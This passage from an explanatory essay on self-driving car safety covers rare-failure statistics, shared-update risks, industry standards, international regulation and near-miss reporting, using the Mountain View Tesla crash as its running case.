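| How often each one causes a dangerous failure | Every 10 million miles | Every 10 billion miles |
| How often they cause one altogether | Every 1 million miles | Every 1 million miles |
| The same, after 30 million miles of testing and repairs | Every 20 million miles | Still about every 1 million miles |

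Each company would see about 30 failures in testing and permanently repair each fault the first time it appeared. The first company would repair nine or ten of its 10 faults. The second would repair about 30 of its 10,000, making its cars only 0.3% safer.

A company can at least find out which position it is in by counting the kinds of failure that have appeared exactly once in a test and dividing by the miles driven. If nobody repairs anything during the test, the result estimates how often new kinds of failure will appear. The first company would have seen one or two kinds of failure exactly once in 30 million miles, and the second nearly 30, which matches the last row of the table. Alan Turing devised the method during the Second World War to estimate how much remains unseen in a sample, and his colleague I. J. Good later published it. Biologists use similar methods to estimate how many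 species they have yet to find. The estimate for cars depends on the engineers' judgement of which failures are of the same kind, and on test conditions that resemble later use. It doesn't show how severe the new failures will be.

Some dangerous failures happen in ordinary situations. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of automated cars' crashes involved no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand. A worn line beside a highway is also ordinary. A company that has not dealt with such cases has little reason to blame its crashes on the heavy tail of rare situations.

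### One error in every car

The rule of three assumes that each mile is an independent trial. This is roughly true when crashes have separate causes, but cars that share software can also fail at once. For example, an update might contain an error that affects every car on the first icy morning of winter. Kalra and Paddock mention cyberattacks as another new source of serious crashes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two fleets each drive 1 billion miles a year and average 10 fatal crashes a year, each of which kills one person:

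| | Separate errors only | Separate errors and a rare shared one |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal crashes in a normal year | 10 on average | 5 on average |
| Chance of a shared failure in any year | None | 1 in 100 |
| Extra fatal crashes if it happens | – | 500 |
| Long-run average per year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of more than 100 in a year | Practically none | 1 in 100 |

The first fleet would have 20 or more fatal crashes in only about 1 year in 300. The second fleet would look twice as safe in 99 years out of 100. Over 20 years, there is an 82% chance that its shared failure would never happen, and in that case regulators who compared the two records would prefer the second fleet throughout.

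More driving between updates does little to reveal the risk that an update contains a disastrous error, because each update counts as one trial however many miles the fleet drives. After 50 harmless updates, by the rule of three, the chance of disaster with each new one could still be as high as about 6%, even if the fleet has driven billions of miles.

Popov and colleagues describe the usual precaution of starting with a few cars and adding more as long as nothing goes wrong. A company can do the same with updates. If it installs an update in 1% of its cars first, an error that would have killed 500 people across the whole fleet might kill about 5 before the company withdraws the update. But this works only if the error shows up during the trial. An error that appears only on ice would go unnoticed in a July trial, and the company could then install the update in every car by December.

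## What safety standards require and what they should require

Trying an update in a few cars first is a sensible precaution, but the applicable standards and laws determine whether a company has to take it. A good test of each standard or law is whether following it would have revealed the error at Mountain View, where Walter Huang's Tesla repeatedly made a small swerve that did no harm on most days.

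### Three engineering standards

Engineers mostly follow voluntary standards, although courts and regulators may treat these as evidence of good practice. ISO 26262, which the International Organization for Standardization first published in 2011, covers danger from faults in a car's electronics, such as a steering motor that jams or a chip that corrupts a number. Engineers rate each possible malfunction by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in situations where it matters, and how easily a driver could prevent harm. The combined rating, from A to D, determines how strictly they must design and test the part.

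This standard would probably have missed the swerve, which the NTSB attributed to the system's limitations, not a broken part. Its rating method could also make such an error look minor, because a malfunction that would otherwise get the strictest rating, D, drops to B if at least 99% of drivers can usually avoid harm. At the imaginary fork described earlier, drivers corrected 999 of every 1,000 steering errors, but traffic of 1,000 cars a day still led to about 1.8 deaths a year.

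ISO 21448 covers harm from a system that works as its engineers designed it, but not well enough. It came out in a preliminary version in 2019 and in full in 2022. Engineers using it sort driving situations into four groups:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Clear lines on a straight road | Worn lines at a fork, after someone has reported a swerve there |
| Unknown | An odd road marking that the software happens to handle well | Worn lines at a fork, before anyone has reported a swerve |

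Companies deal with known hazards by improving the system, restricting its use or warning the driver. They look for unknown hazards through analysis and testing, and keep looking once the car is on sale. They aim to reduce both kinds of hazard enough for the remaining risk to be acceptable, but the company largely decides what is acceptable.

The Mountain View crash is the kind of problem ISO 21448 describes. As far as anyone knows, the camera and steering worked as Tesla had built them, but the software could not reliably interpret a worn lane line beside a fork. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, which would include a driver playing a game. Tesla cannot have breached the standard, because neither version existed when Huang died.

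The standard could have caught the swerve before a crash if the company's engineers reviewed drivers' corrections. The fork would have become a known hazard as soon as an engineer looked at the first report, but it could have stayed unknown until somebody hit the barrier if they reviewed only crashes.

UL 4600, which the American safety organisation UL published in 2020 and Philip Koopman helped write, has a company break its safety case into separate claims and choose measurements that would show if a claim stopped being true. For example, it might claim that its cars stay in their lane or warn someone when they cannot, and count the times they do neither. Each swerve that Huang corrected would then have been evidence against the claim, even though it hurt nobody.

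That makes UL 4600 the best of the three at detecting a harmless error, at least in theory. But it applies to cars that drive without human supervision, so it would not have covered Autopilot. A company also writes its own claims and could leave out the relevant one.

Liu and colleagues think all these standards focus too much on the vehicle's own parts and functions. They want an outside body to test how the car behaves in traffic, without needing to know how it works inside. Independent testing would be an improvement, but in defining behavioural safety they assume that the system already works well enough to perceive the road, so their definition would largely exclude errors in reading lane lines.

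### Waymo's criteria for releasing software

Waymo has published how it decides whether new software is ready. As Liu and colleagues summarise, it considers hazards in the car's architecture, its behaviour and the daily operation of the service. A low predicted collision rate is not enough for approval, because the company's dozen criteria also include performance in simulated conflicts, obedience to traffic rules, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, and problems that have come up in service.

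A separate criterion for traffic rules is a good way to catch errors that seldom hurt anyone. Yet in 2025 Waymo equipped its whole fleet with software that drove past stopped school buses. Its criterion for traffic rules did not prevent this because the tests evidently did not reveal the failure. Waymo also decides for itself what counts as passing, so its criteria are company practice, not a standard that outsiders enforce.

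### What the law requires

The main rules differ in which systems they cover, and some of the most ambitious have not yet taken effect:

| Rules | Systems covered | Benchmark | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Level 3 lane keeping on motorways | Careful and competent driver | In force since 2021 |
| UN Regulation No. 171 | Level 2 driver assistance | None, since a human is driving | In force since September 2024 |
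| UN Regulation No. 185 | Level 3 and above | Careful and competent driver | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Fully automated vehicles in three uses | Comparable manual driving | In force since 2022 |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Cars that need no human monitoring | Careful and competent driver, and safer roads overall | Passed in 2024, full operation planned for late 2027 |
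| China's draft standard | Level 2 driver assistance | Set tests | Planned to start in 2027 |
| US federal law | All vehicles | No unreasonable risk | No specific rule on how well automation must drive |

### The United Nations regulations

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, writes two kinds of rules. Countries such as Japan and the members of the EU apply its UN Regulations as binding law and recognise one another's approvals. Its global technical regulations also involve the United States, China and Canada, but take effect in a country only once it adopts them, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

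Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping at Level 3, where the driver may look away until the car signals the driver to take over. An engaged system must keep the car within its lane markings. In situations that the rule does not specify, it must reduce risk at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to the text quoted in the UK government's *Revised monitoring and control tests and assessment of ALKS against those tests*. Guidance attached to the rule sets this driver's reaction times when another car cuts in at 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. At 60 mph, the car would travel about 100 feet in that time.

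Under this rule, an examiner who saw the Mountain View swerve would have had to fail the car. But Autopilot was a Level 2 system, and the closest UN rule is now Regulation No. 171, on driver assistance, which took effect on 22 September 2024 (UNECE, *UN Regulation No 171*, 2024). It leaves responsibility with the driver but requires the car to check that he is paying attention and to warn him within about five seconds if he looks away from the road.

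Regulation No. 185, the newest, covers automated driving systems in general. The forum voted for it on 24 June 2026, and it should take effect at the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, and it becomes law after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. The estimate of about a month in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) was therefore too short.

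A manufacturer seeking approval will need a safety management system (a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks) and a safety case showing that the car poses no unreasonable risk. It must test the car in simulation, on a track and on real roads. It must also fit a data recorder and keep monitoring the cars after they go on sale. Japan's representative told the forum that the new rules depend more on these measures than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the session reports reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

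This approach works better than a fixed test for a recurring error. Authorities will check whether the manufacturer has considered all reasonably foreseeable conditions, which include a worn line at a fork. If the manufacturer missed that condition, monitoring could still reveal the swerve before anyone died.

Some of the regulation is still vague. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain pointed out in September 2026 that certain requirements have no instructions for assessing them. Japan has raised the problem of systems in which one AI model does everything from perception to steering, because investigators may be unable to find out why such a system made a mistake. A working group has until January 2029 to propose changes. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the regulations but called them a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

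### The European Union, Britain and China

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles that work in a set area, vehicles that follow a set route, and automated valet parking. Much as the two ISO standards do, it separates malfunctions from failures that happen when the system has no fault. Its examples of failures without a fault include missed detections, shadows, sunlight and poor infrastructure, which are similar to the factors in the Mountain View crash. Manufacturers must also consider unlikely but critical situations, such as low sun shining into a camera.

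The regulation defines unreasonable risk as an "overall level of risk" higher than that of comparable manual driving. A footnote in its annexes suggests a target of one death per 10 million hours. At an average of 30 mph, that is one per 300 million miles, less than a third of the American rate for human drivers. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 900 million miles without a death to show that it meets this target, so manufacturers must rely largely on indirect evidence.

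Under the EU's small-series scheme, manufacturers can register only 1,500 vehicles of each type a year, according to Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU law. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that the EU removed the limit for valet parking in March 2026. Such a cap limits how many people an undiscovered error can hurt, but also how much evidence a company can collect.

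Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a named company responsible for how each self-driving car behaves. The person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. The government must write a statement of safety principles aimed at ensuring that the cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and that they make British roads safer. The government called for evidence on the principles in 2025. Until they take effect, the careful and competent driver is a legal benchmark, but there is no official method for applying it.

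Neither the EU regulation nor the British approval system would have applied to Huang's car, because a driver had to supervise it. China has paid more attention to driver assistance since March 2025, when a Xiaomi car that had been using it hit a concrete barrier and three students died. That September, China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for it. The standard would require cars to monitor the driver, prevent the system from engaging outside the conditions it was designed for, record data, and pass tests on tracks and public roads. China is also writing a rule for automated driving systems, based on the UN draft but more detailed.

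The Chinese draft comes closest to addressing everything that went wrong in Huang's car. But a set of test roads might not include a fork like the one where he crashed, and a system can disable itself where lane lines are worn only if it can detect the wear.

### The United States

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can act afterwards if it finds a violation or a defect. No federal standard specifies how well a car must steer itself, so Tesla could sell Autopilot in 2018 without showing a regulator how it behaved at forks in the road.

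This had changed little by late 2026. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* describes the agency's work on how 81 existing standards apply to automated vehicles and other new designs. That work mostly concerns the vehicle and its controls, not how well it drives. In January 2026 the agency asked for comments on the UN's global technical regulation (NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026)). The United States later supported the regulation but does not have to adopt it. In July the agency began revising its own guidance, and it plans chapters on subjects including safety cases and roadworks. The guidance will be voluntary, and the agency is accepting comments until July 2027.

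Members of Congress have proposed further requirements. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would require a safety case for automated driving systems, but would also let each manufacturer sell up to 90,000 vehicles a year that are exempt from some existing standards, up from 2,500 now. The Stay in Your Lane Act, introduced in 2025, would make companies define where their automated systems can work safely and use them only there.

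### The NTSB's recommendations

The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them. After Mountain View it made new recommendations and repeated some from its investigation of a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016. The main ones about cars and phones had mixed results:

| Recommendation | Addressed to | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Test collision-avoidance systems against roadside safety equipment | NHTSA | A 2024 rule on emergency braking covers vehicles and pedestrians, not barriers |
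| Investigate whether Autopilot's limits and foreseeable misuse make it unsafe | NHTSA | An investigation began in 2021, and Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in 2023 |
| Set standards for monitoring drivers at Level 2, then require it | NHTSA and SAE | No federal requirement |
| Limit the system to the conditions it was designed for | Tesla | The recall added checks and alerts, but no complete restriction |
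| Detect more reliably whether drivers are paying attention | Tesla | Tesla began using a camera inside the car in 2021 |
| Block distracting functions on phones while driving, by default | Apple and other phone makers | Driving modes exist, but users can avoid them |

The timing suggests that the NTSB had some influence, but doesn't show how much. NHTSA opened its Autopilot investigation after a series of collisions with emergency vehicles, and might have done so without the NTSB. In 2024 it opened another investigation, this one into whether Tesla's recall had worked.

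The recommendation about barriers was the most specific to Huang's death, and regulators have not adopted it. Automatic braking in the last few seconds would have helped whether the steering error was common or rare, and whether or not he looked up. The difficulty, as in the Key Largo case, is that the system could brake unnecessarily, because cars routinely and safely pass within a few feet of barriers.

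### Average drivers and careful drivers

Before Parliament passed the British Act, the Scottish Law Commission and its English counterpart asked people how safe a self-driving car should be. The options were as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through his own fault, or safer than the average driver. Some respondents thought all three standards were too low.

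The average driver is a practical benchmark because crash records show how often average drivers crash, and because a fleet that is only somewhat better will save lives from the day it replaces them. Those who prefer the careful driver as the benchmark reply that the average includes drunk and texting drivers, and that a company shouldn't be able to sell a car that drives only slightly better than that average. The American public seems to favor a strict benchmark. In a 2024 survey cited by Consumer Reports (2026), 68% of adults wanted stricter safety standards for automated vehicles than for ordinary ones, and 3% wanted less strict ones.

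Nobody knows a careful driver's crash rate, which is the main weakness of using such a driver as a benchmark. Draft UN guidance from July 2026 lets manufacturers compare their cars with a model driver, with rules of good behaviour, or by a combination of methods, without recommending one over another (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*). A manufacturer could therefore choose the comparison that makes its car look best. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to specify how it would measure equivalence to a careful driver before adopting that benchmark.

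It seems best to use crash statistics to judge whether a fleet does better than average drivers, and the careful-driver benchmark to judge what a car did in a particular situation. For example, we can tell without a crash rate that a careful driver would not steer into a gore.

### Total harm and particular failures

The EU's definition of unreasonable risk concerns the overall level of risk, so a fleet could meet it and still swerve at the same fork every morning. Supporters of a limit on total harm say this is right, because separate rules against each kind of mistake could ban a car that would prevent more deaths than it caused. They also fear that regulators would base those rules on human mistakes and overlook the ones only a computer makes.

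One argument for also limiting particular failures is that a driver owes a duty in each encounter. Another is that a regulator can observe a car crossing a lane line or passing a school bus long before there is enough data to measure a death rate. The principles under Britain's Act must aim for both safer roads overall and careful driving.

Much of the disagreement disappears if a company must repair a particular failure but does not automatically face a ban. Its fleet could stay on the road in the meantime, but regulators would need the power to withdraw it if the company did nothing or if the failure was too dangerous to tolerate until it was repaired.

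### Approval before release and correction afterwards

An invented example shows what each approach can find. Suppose a country has 10,000 highway forks, and a new lane-keeping system steers wrongly at one of them on 1 pass in 10. An examiner who drives past 1,000 randomly chosen forks has about a 1% chance of seeing the error. Once 100,000 customers each pass ten forks a day, the system makes the error about ten times a day. If drivers fail to correct 1 error in 1,000, the first uncorrected error comes after 100 days on average, after drivers have corrected about 1,000 others.

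| Time taken to find and repair the error | Corrected errors in that time | Expected uncorrected errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | About 70 | 0.07 |
| 100 days | About 1,000 | 1 |
| 17 months | About 5,200 | 5.2 |

NHTSA took seventeen months to move from the first to the second stage of its investigation into how Tesla's cameras perform in glare. A regulator that waits for crashes before investigating is too slow. Correction after release can work very well, but only if the company reviews the corrected errors and acts within days.

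Supporters of the American system say that approval delays useful technology, that officials cannot keep up with frequent updates, and that rules written too early can lock in bad designs. The AAMVA (2026), which represents the officials who license drivers and register vehicles, supports the UN draft because the draft sets performance goals instead of prescribing designs.

Supporters of approval can point to failures that a paper review might have exposed. An assessor could have asked Uber how its software handled pedestrians away from crosswalks, or asked Cruise how its car would detect a person underneath it. Road testing might never have produced either situation. Consumer Reports adds that a safety case without independent review is only the manufacturer's own assurance. Under the UN system, however, countries recognise one another's approvals, so a manufacturer may look for the most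 lenient authority.

Approval is therefore most useful for checking a company's methods. An assessor is unlikely to find the bad fork, but can find out whether anyone at the company reads reports of corrected swerves, how quickly it can withdraw an update, and whether it tries each update in a few cars first.

### Limits on where a system can be engaged

The NTSB wanted Tesla to restrict its system to its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for. This restriction would matter most on undivided roads like the one near Key Largo. A company can enforce it with a map, so drivers don't have to remember the limits in the manual.

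A company that relies on a limit to argue that its car is safe should not depend on the customer to remember that limit. Tesla's view that the driver should decide where to use lane keeping still has some merit, because drivers may benefit from it on roads the manufacturer left off its map, and maps go out of date.

Restricting Autopilot by type of road would not have saved Huang, who was on a divided highway, the kind of road it was meant for. Restricting it based on lane markings might have, but the car would have had to detect that it could not read the markings properly, and the study by Yang, Ding and colleagues suggests that cars are still bad at this. Switching the system off at places where drivers keep having to correct it would be more reliable.

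### Driver monitoring

Monitoring the driver protects against many different errors, including those nobody has discovered. Until recently, most cars could detect only whether the driver's hands were on the wheel. The NTSB contrasted Autopilot's slow reminders with a UN steering rule that required a visual warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel. But the UN rule would not have required a warning at Mountain View, because the car had gone only six seconds without detecting hands on the wheel before the crash.

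A camera that tracks the driver's eyes is better. Since July 2026 all new cars in the EU have had to warn a driver who looks down for more than about 3.5 seconds at higher speeds. Huang's car began its swerve 5.9 seconds before the impact. If he had looked down at that moment, the warning would have come 2.4 seconds before the impact, slightly less than the average time drivers need to take over. If he had already been looking at the game for a while, as seems likely, it would have come before the swerve and might well have saved him.

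Opponents of driver monitoring worry about privacy and about false alarms that drivers learn to ignore or defeat. The privacy problem is manageable if the car processes the images itself and does not keep them. False alarms are a stronger objection, since the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that new Autopilot users learned to satisfy its warnings quickly. A system that slows the car and refuses to re-engage after repeated warnings is harder to ignore. Manufacturers that monitor drivers must still fix steering errors, because even an attentive driver will occasionally miss one.

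UN negotiators are considering a related rule for Level 3 cars. Canada, the Netherlands and others want the car to suspend films, games and similar activities on its own screens as soon as it begins handing control back to the driver. The proposal would not affect games on the driver's phone, where Huang was probably playing his.

### Reporting near misses

American companies have to report certain crashes involving automated and Level 2 systems. For Level 2, these are now mostly crashes in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist. The swerves that Huang corrected would not have to be reported. In 2026 NHTSA asked to renew the reporting requirement for three years in a streamlined form, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. The UN's new regulation goes further by requiring prompt reports of serious events and periodic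 reports on wider trends.

Reporting near misses is the measure most likely to catch a small recurring error, because it doesn't require anyone to be hurt first. Companies object that it would produce enormous amounts of useless data. If drivers corrected a car once every 1,000 miles, a fleet that drove a billion miles a year would generate a million reports, many of them about drivers who just wanted to change lanes. A company might also record less if its records could be used against it in court.

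The choice of what to measure also matters. In October 2026 the European Commission presented the UN working group with research on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, the crash could be correctly identified from the distance to the vehicle ahead about 88% of the time. At Mountain View, a regulator that collected only such data would have seen nothing wrong, because this measure would have improved as the danger grew. The sedan in front stayed in its lane when the Tesla left it, so the road ahead of the Tesla appeared empty.

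A narrower rule could avoid most of these problems. Companies would report a place only when several drivers had sharply corrected the same software there within a month. The report would include how many times cars had passed the place without trouble. In the example of the 10,000 forks, the faulty one would qualify for reporting on the first day. The company would have to record where each correction happened, which the log that investigators recovered from Huang's car did not show. It would also have to report its mileage, as Consumer Reports recommends, so that a regulator could tell whether a fork had many corrections because it was dangerous or because many cars passed through it.
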